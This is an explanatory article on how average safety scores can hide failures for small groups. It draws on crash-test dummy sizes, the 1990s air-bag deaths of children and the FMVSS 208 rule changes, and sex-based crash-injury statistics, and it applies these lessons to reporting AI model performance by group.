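# Aggregate safety metrics that hide failures on less common groups

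## How an average safety score can hide a failing group

An aggregate metric is one number that summarises results over a whole test population, usually an average weighted by how common each case is. The test population is the set of people, dummies, prompts or cases used to test a system, and it may be quite different from the people who later use that system. Car regulators and AI developers both use aggregate metrics because a single number makes it easier for an official to approve or refuse a product and for a buyer to choose one. But a system that protects most people well and a few people badly can still have a good average.

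A group is any part of the population that a system affects, defined by a personal trait, a language, a situation or some combination of these. Examples include women, back-seat passengers and people who write to a chatbot in Tamil. An intersectional group is defined by two or more traits together, such as older women. Disaggregated results show each group's result separately, and the worst-group result is the result for the group on which the system does worst.

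### The arithmetic

Divide a population into groups that do not overlap. Write w for a group's share of the population and f for its failure rate. The overall failure rate F is then

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where the shares add up to 1. Now suppose that a million people each put one request to an AI system, and that 2% of them speak a less common language which the system handles poorly. The developer then ships an update.

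| | Share | Failure rate before | Failures before | Failure rate after | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 98% | 1% | 9,800 | 0.5% | 4,900 |
| Small group | 2% | 20% | 4,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1.38% | 13,800 | 1.09% | 10,900 |

The overall failure rate falls by about a fifth, while the small group's rate rises by half. A developer who published only the bottom row would truthfully report an improvement, since 2,900 fewer requests fail, and that is a real argument for the update. But the bottom row doesn't show that the update reduced failures for some people and increased them for others.

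With a 98 to 2 split, an improvement of one percentage point for the large group offsets a deterioration of up to 49 points for the small one, so a team that works only to lower F has very little reason to look at the small group.

An overall failure rate limits how high any one group's failure rate can be, since no group can account for more than all of the failures. The limit is the overall rate divided by the group's share of users, so it is loose for small groups. At an overall rate of 1.09%, a group that makes up 2% of users could have a failure rate as high as 54.5%. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit exceeds 100%, so the system could fail every user in the group.

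All this assumes the test population has the same mix of groups as the users, which it often doesn't. If the small group supplied only 0.5% of the test cases, the system would score about 1.1% before the update, almost exactly what it scores after the update with the true mix. If the small group supplied no cases, the score would be 1%.

### How a car passes, and how it gets its stars

Certification is a declaration by a maker or an authority that a product meets the minimum standard for sale or use. A rating is a published score that compares products above that minimum. American cars go through both. *Vehicle Safety* (2023), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the two processes.

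Manufacturers certify their own models as complying with the federal safety standards. They may rely on simulations or engineering analysis, but they generally run the official crash tests because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) buys and crashes a sample of vehicles to check. A model either passes or fails, and it cannot be sold if the head injury value calculated from a dummy's sensors exceeds the legal limit. Ratings come from NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program, which began in 1978 and awards up to five stars. A poor rating makes a car harder to sell but doesn't keep it off the market.

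Both routes depend on the crash test dummy, a model of a human body with sensors in the head, neck and chest that record acceleration, force and how far the chest compresses during a crash. Engineers turn those readings into estimates of injury with a risk curve, which gives the probability of, say, a skull fracture at a given force. They derive these curves largely from tests on cadavers. A dummy's biofidelity is how closely its response matches that of a human body. A star rating therefore relies on several inferences about what would happen to a living passenger, and each inference can hold better for some bodies than for others.

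Crash test dummies come in percentile sizes. The 50th percentile is the median size for a particular population, as the dummy maker Humanetics explains, so the 50th percentile male represents a man of median size, not an adult of median size. In NHTSA's *crash test dummies* listing, the version for frontal tests represents a height of 5 feet 9 inches and weighs 171 pounds. The 5th percentile female represents a height of 4 feet 11 inches and weighs 108 pounds. It was smaller than about 95% of women when the size was set.

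Those sizes are based on body measurements that are decades old. Americans have since grown heavier, and the average woman now weighs 161 pounds, closer to the male dummy's weight than to the female dummy's. As of January 2023, the federal tests used four adult dummies, two mid-sized males and two small females, and none represented an average woman. NHTSA officials told GAO that in the ratings the mid-sized male represents the average adult of both sexes. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested that assumption by crashing two car seats at 16 km/h with an average female and an average male dummy. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and Svensson concluded that results from one sex's dummy alone are not enough to understand how the other responds.

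### Three ways a group drops out of the results

Some safety tests leave a group out entirely. More than 40% of American adults are obese, but no dummy in the federal crash tests represents them. Some carmakers use a 95th percentile male dummy, at 6 feet 2 inches and 223 pounds, when they develop restraints, but GAO found that NHTSA had not evaluated it for use in regulation. That dummy might not help much anyway, because its designers scaled it up from the mid-sized male without adding fat at the abdomen, where seat belts tend to fit heavier people badly. Tests can therefore miss large groups as well as small minorities.

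In other cases the test includes the group, but the average hides its failures. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a short standard record of how an AI model performs, gives a small example. The researchers split the errors of a program that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities by gender and age. When the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. It also tended to miss real smiles among men as a whole. Splitting the results by gender alone would have revealed the missed smiles but hidden how often the smile labels were wrong for older men. The researchers could not check results by skin type because the photographs carried no labels for it. Darker-skinned people may well have been in the test, but no one could separate out their results.

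A court can also miss harm to a group by looking only at broader categories. Mitchell and colleagues describe the 1976 case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a suit against General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired both women and Black people. But the women it hired were white secretaries and the Black people it hired were male factory workers, so neither category showed that Black women were excluded.

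The third way is harder to spot. Testers test the group and report its result separately, but they use an instrument that does not measure it properly. The small female dummy used in frontal crash tests is essentially a scaled-down male. According to GAO, it does not reflect most of the general differences between female and male bodies, such as wider hips, less muscle and a lower centre of gravity, which can change how a seat belt sits. The limits used to judge its readings are also largely scaled down from the male limits. The dummy has no sensors in the lower legs, where women run a greater risk of injury than men. A results table could therefore show a passing value for women in every row and still miss lower-leg injuries.

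An AI test can also include a group but measure it badly. Mitchell and colleagues used artificial template sentences, with words such as "gay" or "lesbian" swapped in, to test a program that scores online comments for toxicity. They note that these sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. A fair score on them is weak evidence about how the program treats what gay people actually write. Publishing separate results for each group therefore fixes the averaging problem, but it doesn't help a group that the test left out or measured badly.

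### How crash dummies came into the AI debate

Carol Reiley seems to have been early in comparing crash-test dummies with AI systems that fail some groups. In a 2016 article, *When Bias in Product Design Means Life or Death*, Reiley compared dummies modelled on the average man with a computer vision system that reportedly failed to recognise darker-skinned people, and worried about self-driving cars that depend on such systems. The first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, March 2018) likened male dummies to unrepresentative data, but the January 2020 version keeps only the parallels with electronics and medicine. The comparison became established in the AI literature mostly through two later works.

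In "Model Cards for Model Reporting", Mitchell and colleagues wrote that crash-test dummies with female characteristics were introduced only after researchers had found women more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. They also cited drugs that companies had tested only on men, which led to overdosing in women. They concluded that developers should publish a model's results for each relevant group and for intersectional groups, as the US drug regulator already required for clinical trials.

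Their history is right about side-impact tests. When a new series of side-impact ratings began in June 2003, The Auto Channel (2003) quoted its spokesman as calling it the first American consumer test programme with a dummy representing small women. Frontal tests had a different history, as regulators added the small female dummy partly because air bags were killing and injuring small occupants. "Female characteristics" also overstates how specifically the dummy represented women, since The Auto Channel described it as the size of a short woman or a 12-year-old child. The inference still holds despite these corrections, because it depends only on a separate look at one group having revealed harm that the standard test had missed.

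Gebru (2019), in the handbook chapter *Race and Gender*, credits Mitchell and colleagues with the parallel and generalizes from it that products built and tested on a homogeneous group work best for that group. Gebru also makes the stronger claim that testing on male dummies led to crashes that disproportionately killed women and children. Comparing outcomes for women and men cannot establish this by itself, because women and men also tend to drive different cars and have different crashes.

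The two works differ on the remedy. Gebru argues that the root problem is who builds the technology and who sets its goals, and that some tools do harm however accurate they are. Gebru's example is software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, which can misgender transgender people or expose them in public. Reporting error rates by group would not answer that objection. The dummies, though, are better evidence about testing than about who does the building. Making a team more varied does not guarantee that it will publish more than a single average, and a uniform team can test every group it is able to name. A reader can accept the argument for reporting results by group and remain undecided about the rest.

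### Where the comparison gives out

Human bodies vary in ways that anyone can measure. Saul's *Description and Performance of the Hybrid III Three-Year-Old, Six-Year-Old* compares six sizes in the main family of frontal crash-test dummies, from a 22-pound infant to a 223-pound man, using only weight, standing height and sitting height. This coarse scheme leaves out bone density, fat distribution and the range of positions in which people sit, but a regulator can still compare any passenger with the range of sizes and see who falls outside it.

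General AI systems have no agreed list of uses from which to draw a test population. The same chatbot may help with homework, a tenancy dispute and a question about medication, in dozens of languages. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to name the foreseeable factors that may affect performance, including the groups of people, the recording equipment and the surroundings, and to explain any omissions from their tests. This is manageable for a smile detector, but the number of combinations grows quickly for a general system. Ten yes-or-no traits already define 1,024 intersectional groups, without counting the different uses people have for the system.

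AI systems also change after testing. A car's crash structure stays much as it was when the maker certified the model, and NHTSA specifies its dummies in detail so that repeated tests give similar results. An AI developer, by contrast, can replace the model behind a product overnight. The first version of the toxicity program performed poorly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and by the fifth version its developers had made its performance much more even. The update in the worked example made performance worse for the small group. A test of the old version would not have revealed either change. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want a new card with every release. For a product that changes every few weeks, that means retesting every group every few weeks, which is much more work than crashing each new car model once.

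## Case investigations: air bags approved with one adult male dummy

Before 2000, the official US frontal crash tests used only the 50th percentile male dummy. The tests were part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 208 (FMVSS 208), which sets the minimum protection for people in the front seats. Engineers crashed the car into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, once with the dummies belted and once without belts, and the car passed if the readings for the head, chest and thighs stayed below set limits. The standard had no limit for neck injury and did not test what an air bag did to someone sitting very near it.

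The unbelted test made sense because only 14% of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, as Kahane noted in *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (1996), an analysis for NHTSA. The government's 1984 rule therefore required restraints that worked without any action by the occupant. Carmakers could at first meet the rule with automatic belts, but buyers preferred air bags, and in 1991 Congress ordered air bags for all new cars and light trucks by the end of the decade.

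### Why the test favoured a forceful bag

When a car hits a barrier at 30 mph, an unbelted man keeps moving forward at close to that speed until something stops him. The air bag has to fill before he reaches the steering wheel, and it has to hold enough gas that a heavy man won't flatten it and hit the wheel. The simplest way to do both is to pump in a lot of gas very quickly.

The belted test did little to change this. It is easier to pass than the unbelted test at the same speed, so designers tuned the bag for the unbelted test and then ran the belted one as a check, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that later replaced these tests.

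Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, places the high risk from a bag that fills this fast in the first two or three inches of its path. Someone whose head or chest is there can be hit by the cover as the bag bursts through it. The bag can also mould to the person's body and then spring out to its full shape. Unlike seat belts and padding, which only absorb energy in a crash, an air bag also adds some. The male dummy could not register any of this because it sat halfway along the seat track, well away from those first few inches when the bag fired.

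Late deployment also put small drivers at risk. In crashes where the car slowed gradually, some air bags fired after a short driver had already hit the steering wheel, even with a belt on. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1998), the proposal that preceded the new rule, conceded that cars could pass the test with the male dummy without properly protecting small adults.

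Sources disagree about whether the test forced carmakers to build such bags. Mercatus Center's *Advanced Air Bags*, a comment on the 1998 proposal from a research centre sceptical of regulation, argued that it did and called the deaths a regulatory failure. NHTSA replied in effect that the standard had always let designers use gentler systems, and that one of its contractors had built two-stage inflators to spare children as early as 1981. Later crash tests support NHTSA on the engineering. NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) reports that, of 14 vehicles with redesigned air bags tested at 30 mph with the male dummy, 12 met the driver limits and 13 met the passenger limits. A gentler bag could therefore often have passed the old test, but a forceful bag passed too, and the test gave no credit to a carmaker that paid for a gentler one.

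The government discussed the risk to people close to the air bag in 1977 and again in 1984. In 1991, before any infant had been hurt, NHTSA warned parents not to put a rear-facing child seat in front of an air bag. It had no test for this at-risk group until years later.

### What the investigators counted

NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations programme uncovered the deaths by examining individual crashes. It confirmed its first death from a frontal air bag in 1991 and its first child death in 1993. For each crash, investigators record how suddenly the car lost speed, whether the driver braked beforehand, how the victim was sitting, and which object caused each injury.

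One case in NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) involved a five-month-old girl in California in September 1995. She was correctly strapped into a rear-facing seat in the front of a Toyota Camry, and the car lost less than 10 mph in the crash. She died of skull fractures and a brain injury, which investigators traced to the air bag, its cover flap and the back of her child seat. Case investigations like this one provide very strong evidence of how an injury happened. The crash was far too mild to be a likely cause of death, and the injuries matched the path of the bag.

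By 1 April 2000 the programme had confirmed 158 deaths caused by air bags: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Another 38 cases were still open. NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 lives over roughly the same period. These totals strongly favour air bags, but the balance differs sharply between the two front seats.

| | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths from air bags | Lives saved per death |
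|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 4,496 | 60 | 75 |
| Front passengers | 807 | 98 | 8 |
| Everyone | 5,303 | 158 | 34 |

The passenger row averages over two very different groups, children and older passengers. Of the 98 dead, 92 were children. NHTSA published no estimate of how many children passenger bags saved. The closest figures are Kahane's for 1986 to 1995, when passenger bags saved an estimated 88 people aged 13 or older and apparently killed 14 children.

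Kahane also looked for the net effect on child passengers by comparing deaths in cars with and without passenger bags. The results suggested a higher risk of death with the bag for children up to 12, but only some were statistically significant, and they varied so much with the method that the 1996 analysis gave no figure. The 2006 evaluation, however, reported that by late 1995 the analyses showed a significant increase in children's overall risk and a significant net benefit for teenagers and adults.

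That evaluation also shows how concentrated the harm was. The table covers deaths from 1990 to 2003 in seats with first-generation air bags.

| Front-seat occupant | Deaths in frontal crashes | Deaths caused by the air bag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants under 1 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| Children aged 1 to 5 | 158 | 80 | 51% |
| Children aged 6 to 10 | 117 | 37 | 32% |
| Children aged 11 and 12 | 34 | 2 | 6% |
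| Passengers aged 13 and over | 3,899 | 9 | 0.2% |
| Drivers | 29,361 | 78 | 0.3% |

Across all these people, the air bag caused about 0.7% of the deaths. For infants it caused nearly two-thirds.

Air bags may also have saved some children, so these shares don't directly give the net effect. Air bags caused 146 of the 351 child deaths, so to break even they would have had to prevent 146 others, or about 42% of the deaths that would have happened without them. Kahane estimated in 1996 that air bags prevented 27% of deaths among passengers aged 13 and over in purely frontal crashes, where air bags work best. It seems unlikely that the first bags did so much better for small children than for adults.

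Investigators could not have made any of these comparisons from case files alone. The files cover children who died or were badly hurt but don't count those who rode in front of an air bag unharmed, so they can't be used to work out how risky the seat was. To estimate that risk, analysts needed the national census of fatal crashes and vehicle registration data.

The counts are also incomplete. The programme counts only deaths in low- or moderate-speed crashes that the person would otherwise have survived, so it would miss someone killed by an air bag in a violent crash. Confirmation is also slow. NHTSA had confirmed 158 deaths by April 2000, but the 2009 tables list 198 from crashes before 2000. Investigators did not take up one infant's death, in October 1998, until January 2001.

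### Closeness to the bag

The people killed seemed at first to fall into separate groups of infants, small children and short women. NHTSA concluded that what they had in common was being very close to the air bag when it began to inflate, rather than their height, weight, sex or age.

Eighteen of the 92 children were infants in rear-facing seats, which hold a baby's head right up against the dashboard. Almost all of the other 74 were riding without a belt or child seat, or were using one wrongly, and most slid forward when the driver braked. Most of the adults were also unbelted, although 18 of the 60 drivers are known to have worn their belts properly.

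In the final count, only 33 of the 92 drivers killed were women 5 feet 2 inches or shorter. A standard that treated "short women" as the at-risk group would have missed nearly two-thirds of the drivers killed and all of the children. It would also have included many short women who were fairly safe, since NHTSA advised that a belted driver with 10 inches between breastbone and air bag avoids any serious risk. A group defined by distance from the air bag fits the deaths much better. Defining test groups by the cause of harm is useful well beyond car safety.

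Investigators confirmed a case, however, only if the air bag itself had caused the injury. A bag can hardly injure someone sitting well away from it, so nearly every confirmed case was bound to involve someone close to the bag. Showing that closeness raises the risk requires varying the distance while keeping everything else the same.

In laboratory tests, NHTSA crashed a 1999 Acura RL at 30 mph with an unbelted 5th percentile female dummy in the driver's seat, first with the seat fully forward and then with it three inches further back. The neck injury score fell from 1.29, above the limit of 1.0, to 0.74. This is only one pair of crashes with one car model, but the result agrees with the case files and doesn't have their selection problem.

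Personal traits still matter because they affect who sits close to the air bag. A short driver may have to sit near the wheel to reach the pedals, and an infant can't choose where the seat goes. An analysis without sex and height would hide that some people can't easily follow the advice to move back.

### The 1997 change: an easier test for the same dummy

In 1996 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, called for passenger air bag tests that reflected real crashes, with braking, children out of position and the seat fully forward. New tests of that kind would take years, so in the meantime NHTSA made the existing test easier.

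From 19 March 1997, carmakers could replace the unbelted barrier crash with a sled test. The car sits on a sled that accelerates sharply backwards, so the dummies move forward as they would in a crash, and the air bags fire at a preset moment. The standard sled run was gentler than a barrier crash at 30 mph, and NHTSA later judged it roughly equal to one at 22 mph. Engineers could therefore use less gas in the air bags without proving that the car still passed the harder test. Kahane found that peak pressure fell by 13% on average in both seats. Pressure also built up more slowly, by 24% for drivers and 18% for passengers.

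The dummy was still the 50th percentile male. To allow air bags that were safer for children, NHTSA had relaxed a test of how well the bags protected men, but the new option included no test of whether children were safer.

The rate of deaths caused by air bags nonetheless fell quickly. NHTSA found 1.43 deaths per million registered vehicles in the first 27 months on the road for 1996 and 1997 models, and 0.48 for 1998 models, a drop of 66%. Some of the drop came from a change in behaviour, as the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back of cars with passenger air bags rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

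Kahane's later figures make it possible to separate the two effects, at least roughly. They give the number of children killed by air bags per billion vehicle-years, meaning one vehicle registered for one year:

| Air bags | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 1990–1997 | 886.7 |
| First generation | 1998–2003 | 353.0 |
| Certified with the sled test | 1998–2003 | 61.6 |

The first two rows cover the same type of bag, so the 60% fall between them must come mostly from families moving children to the back or restraining them better. The last two rows cover the same years, so the 83% fall between them mostly reflects the new bags. The split isn't perfect, since people with newer cars may also be more careful about where their children sit.

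Before the change to weaker air bags, NHTSA thought that deaths among unbelted adults might rise by as much as 16%, because a weaker bag might not stop them from hitting the steering wheel. Kahane found no significant change in the risk of death for drivers or for passengers aged 13 and over, belted or unbelted. Children's overall risk of death in frontal crashes fell by 45%. The extra force of the original bags had killed children while giving adults little or no added protection.

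### The 2000 rule

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2000) announced a permanent fix in May 2000, acknowledging that the standard had until then required only one dummy. The new rule required five: a 50th percentile male, a 5th percentile female, and children aged one, three and six. Carmakers had to phase in the first set of new requirements between September 2003 and August 2006.

Some of the new tests added a small adult female dummy to the old crashes. Both she and the adult male dummy had to pass the unbelted barrier test, now at up to 25 mph and with her seat moved fully forward, and a belted test at up to 30 mph. Another test checked for air bags that fire too late by crashing one side of the car's front into a barrier that crumples, at up to 25 mph. The rule also added a limit for neck injury.

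Other tests cover people who are very close to the air bag when it inflates. For the driver's side, engineers place the small female dummy against the steering wheel of a stationary car and set off the air bag. The dummy represents anyone slumped against the wheel, man or woman. For the passenger's side, carmakers can do the same with child dummies against the dashboard, or fit sensors that switch the bag off when a child is in the seat. NHTSA had also proposed a moving test that included braking before the crash, much as the safety board wanted, but dropped it after commenters argued it was unworkable.

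NHTSA estimated that pre-1998 air bags, if installed in every vehicle, would put 187 people a year at risk of death in low-speed crashes, including 123 infants and children. Technology that met the new tests could prevent up to 179 of those deaths if it worked reliably, at a cost of $21 to $128 per vehicle.

The rule still had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12. Starting in September 2007, it raised the belted test speed to 35 mph, but only for the male dummy, because NHTSA had little data on whether cars could pass with the small female dummy at that speed.

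The Mercatus Center objected to the whole approach. It argued that people differ in size and in how much risk they accept, so NHTSA should inform buyers and let them have a switch to turn the air bag off. A switch helps a family that has to carry a baby in the front. But the argument depends on the buyer being the person harmed or protected by the choice, and most of the people air bags had killed were children, who had no say in it.

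### 25 or 30 mph

The most disputed issue was the top speed of the unbelted test. Carmakers, air bag suppliers, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph. Public Citizen, Consumers Union and other consumer groups wanted to go back to 30 mph.

Carmakers argued, according to NHTSA's technical analysis, that the two adult dummies need different bags. A deep bag, which reaches well back from the wheel, gives an unbelted man more distance to slow down and so puts less force on his chest. But if a small woman has her seat forward, the same bag hits her while it is still inflating and strains her neck. A faster test requires a deeper or stiffer bag, which makes it harder to protect both.

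Consumer groups replied that some cars already protected both groups, and NHTSA's own results partly support them. NHTSA crashed seven production vehicles at 30 mph with an unbelted small female dummy, but only three met every limit in both front seats. The 1999 Saturn SL1 passed the crash tests with both adult dummies and the test with the small female dummy against the steering wheel. The 1998 Ford Taurus passed both crash tests but failed the test against the wheel.

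NHTSA estimated the effects in the worst case, in which carmakers built their bags to do no more than pass the test. Bags built for 30 mph would save 229 or 394 more lives than bags built for 25 mph, depending on the method, but would also cause 1,345 more serious injuries. The additional people saved would mostly be unbelted teenagers and adults in fast crashes, while those injured would mostly be people close to the bag in slow crashes.

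Judged by total deaths alone, 30 mph was the better choice. NHTSA had at first leaned towards phasing it in later, but chose 25 mph as an interim limit because it thought uncertainty should be resolved in favour of the people who had been most at risk. After 1997 carmakers had kept air bag performance well above the required minimum, and NHTSA thought they would do so again, which would make the difference in lives saved small or nil.

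A two-stage inflator could ease the conflict by filling the bag gently in a mild crash and fully in a severe one. But NHTSA pointed out that a 30 mph test with the small female dummy so far forward might push designers to speed up the gentle stage, which would bring back some of the danger to anyone against the bag. The choice of test speed was therefore partly a judgement about how soon carmakers could solve this problem and who should bear the risk until then.

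### Deaths after the redesign

By 1 January 2009, the confirmed total had reached 296 deaths: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 28,244 lives, including 5,117 front passengers. Deaths by year of crash peaked at 52 in 1997 and fell to 13 in 2003, two in 2007 and one in 2008. Nearly 90% of the deaths happened in vehicles built before 1998, according to NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations*, which announced in January 2010 that the regular counts would stop.

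Most of that fall came before carmakers had to start phasing in the new tests in September 2003, so much of it was due to the weaker bags of 1998 and the move of children to the back seat. The 2000 rule required carmakers to protect people close to the bag, so that their safety no longer depended on carmakers choosing to use weaker bags or on parents knowing where to seat a child.

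## Crash records: which occupants are hurt more, and why

Unlike the air bag case files, crash databases also record people who were unhurt. American analysts mainly use two kinds. The first, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, covers every crash on public roads since 1975 in which someone died within 30 days. The second is a national sample of about 4,000 police-reported crashes a year. Technicians investigate each crash, and statisticians weight the cases so that the sample represents the whole country.

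Men fare worse than women in the raw numbers. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), a study for NHTSA, combined national samples from 2000 to 2022. In its weighted counts, about 0.44% of males aged 13 or over in frontal crashes died, compared with 0.24% of females. But men were also less likely to wear a seat belt, and they speed and drink before driving more often. Raw death rates reflect both how well a car protects people and how they came to crash, so analysts compare women and men in similar crashes.

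### How analysts match the crashes

One method, double-pair comparison, compares deaths among drivers and front passengers in the same cars. Suppose 60 drivers die for every 50 passengers when a woman drives with a male passenger, and 50 drivers die for every 50 passengers when a man does. The male passengers' deaths indicate how severe each set of crashes was. Dividing 60/50 by 50/50 gives 1.2, so a female driver is 20% more likely to die than a male driver. Both people are in the same car and the same crash, so differences in vehicle size and driving style largely cancel out. The method only works for cars with two people in front, at least one of whom died.

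The other common method is logistic regression. Analysts estimate how each factor, such as belt use or crash severity, changes the odds of injury, and compare women with men while holding the other factors fixed. This method can include people who were alone in the vehicle or survived, but it can only adjust for factors that investigators recorded.

Logistic regression produces an odds ratio, which people often misread as a ratio of risks. If 20 of 100 people are injured, the risk is 20% and the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The two ratios are close when injuries are rare but differ more when injuries are common. Risks of 2% and 1% give a risk ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.02. Risks of 60% and 40% give a risk ratio of 1.5 but an odds ratio of 2.25, so it would be wrong to say the first group is "2.25 times as likely" to be injured.

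### Deaths: a gap that has narrowed

The best-known figure comes from Kahane's *Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies for Older Occupants and Women* (2013), which applied double-pair comparison to 154,467 vehicles in fatal crashes. Women in front seats were 17% (plus or minus 1.5 percentage points) more likely to die than men of the same age in similar crashes. The figure applies mostly to old cars, because 78% of the vehicles had no air bags.

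In *Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (2022), Noh, Atwood and colleagues repeated the analysis with crashes up to 2019 and separated the vehicles by model year. The later model-year groups in this table overlap.

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1999 | 19.9% ± 1.3 | 213,980 |
| 2000–2020 | 9.4% ± 2.2 | 41,586 |
| 2010–2020 | 6.3% ± 5.4 | 7,107 |
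| 2015–2020 | 2.9% ± 9.8 | 2,182 |

The estimate in the last row is very uncertain. Its interval runs from 6.9% lower risk for women to 12.7% higher risk, so the gap in the newest cars could have vanished or be larger than the average for all models since 2000. The data do rule out a gap as large as the one in twentieth-century cars. A direct comparison of 2010–2020 models with 1960–1999 models gives better evidence of progress, with the gap falling by 13.6 points, plus or minus 5.6.

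Even these results average over groups that differ. For belted people in light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans) with the latest belts and air bags, women's extra risk was 5.3%. That figure averages a 7.6% lower risk for female drivers (± 11.0) and an 18.1% higher risk for female front passengers (± 15.7). Only the passenger result is statistically distinguishable from zero, and Noh and colleagues did not test whether women's extra risk differs between drivers and passengers. In crashes that struck the occupant's own side of the vehicle, women's extra risk in 2010–2020 models was still 26.9% (± 21.4).

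The gap between female and male drivers also varies with age. Across all model years, female drivers had a 26.7% higher risk than male drivers of the same age at 16 to 24, but a 6.5% lower risk at 65 and over. A single figure for women therefore understates the gap for young women and wrongly shows a higher risk for older women.

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, focused on 25-year-olds. In passenger car crashes from 2010 to 2020, women of that age were 11.7% more likely to die than men (confidence interval 4.0% to 20.7%). This is consistent with the small gap in new cars, because Abrams and Bass grouped the data by the year of the crash, and many of the cars on the road in 2010 were old. Noh and colleagues also found a larger gap, 9.1% (± 3.3), when they included cars of every age in crashes from 2015 to 2019. Women who drive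 older cars haven't yet benefited fully from the newer designs.

### Injuries: clearest in the limbs

Most people hurt in crashes survive, and the evidence on injuries differs from the evidence on deaths. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) used the national sample from 1998 to 2008 and found that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers in comparable crashes (confidence interval 28% to 70%).

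Investigators grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). Grade 2, moderate, includes many broken bones and concussions, and grade 3, serious, includes a collapsed lung. *Automobile Injury Trends in the Contemporary Fleet* (Forman, Poplin and colleagues, 2019) studied belted front-seat occupants in frontal crashes. Women had 2.4 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury, 1.7 times their odds of a serious or worse one, and 3.8 times their odds of an ankle injury. The widely quoted figure of 73% higher odds appears to come from the result for serious injuries. Consumer Reports gave it as the odds of "being injured", which doesn't distinguish between the grades.

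Craig and colleagues ran a much broader study, which included occupants aged 13 or over in every seat, whether belted or not. They studied 25 injury outcomes, from moderate head injuries to death, in each of six crash types: frontal, near-side, far-side, rear, those four combined, and rollover. This produced 150 models, each with up to 22 factors besides sex. The table gives women's odds relative to men's, with 95% confidence intervals.

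| Outcome | Frontal crashes | Front, side and rear combined | Rollovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, moderate or worse | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | 1.39 (1.18–1.63) | 1.55 (1.06–2.27) |
| Any injury, serious or worse | 1.16 (0.94–1.45) | 1.15 (0.97–1.35) | 1.61 (1.14–2.27) |
| Death | 0.82 (0.64–1.05) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) | 1.05 (0.72–1.53) |
| Foot or ankle, moderate or worse | 2.28 (1.23–4.21) | 2.17 (1.25–3.75) | 2.84 (1.26–6.42) |
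| Head, moderate or worse | 1.33 (1.09–1.62) | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) | 1.77 (1.12–2.80) |
| Head, serious or worse | 0.81 (0.53–1.25) | 0.85 (0.63–1.14) | 1.43 (1.02–2.00) |
| Chest, serious or worse | 1.19 (0.85–1.66) | 1.09 (0.83–1.43) | 1.92 (1.23–3.01) |

Women had significantly higher odds in 39 of the 150 models (26%), and men in none. In the other 111 models, the odds were higher for women in 81 and for men in 30, but not significantly.

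The differences are clearest for moderate injuries, especially to the feet and ankles. Only 15 of the 78 models for serious or worse injuries showed a significant difference, and eight of those were for rollovers, which involved about 4% of the occupants. In frontal crashes, women did not have significantly higher odds of serious injury in any part of the body. But some of the confidence intervals for those odds are wide, so a real difference could have gone undetected.

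The death ratios below 1 seem to conflict with Noh and colleagues' findings, so Craig and colleagues made their sample more like the earlier one. The odds ratio rose to 0.99 when they kept only vehicles in which someone had died, and to 1.12 when they kept only those with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom had died. None of these results was statistically significant, but they suggest that much of the disagreement comes from which crashes each team counted.

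### How much weight the 150 models can bear

Craig and colleagues found a significant sex difference in 39 of 150 models, all in the same direction. If sex made no difference, about 7 or 8 models would reach significance by chance, roughly half in each direction, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

But these 39 results aren't independent, because the combined model reuses everyone from the frontal, side and rear models, and a broken ankle counts as both a foot injury and a lower-limb injury. Without the combined models, 27 of 125 results are significant, compared with about six expected by chance. The remaining overlap doesn't change the expected number, but it makes false positives more likely to cluster, so a simple count overstates the evidence.

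Agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it seems. Forman's team and Craig's team both found a large gap in ankle injuries, but they analyzed many of the same crashes because both used the national sample that ended in 2015.

Missing data are a bigger worry. About 68% of occupants lacked at least one item that the models needed, and 47% lacked the change in speed during the crash, a key measure of severity. Craig and colleagues filled the gaps with values borrowed from other occupants, repeated this ten times and combined the results. Women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were higher than men's with or without this step, but the size of the gap depended heavily on how missing data were handled. In the combined crashes, women's odds were 1.39 times men's with the gaps filled and 1.85 times with complete records alone. For the foot and ankle, they were 2.17 times men's with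 the gaps filled and 4.22 times with complete records alone.

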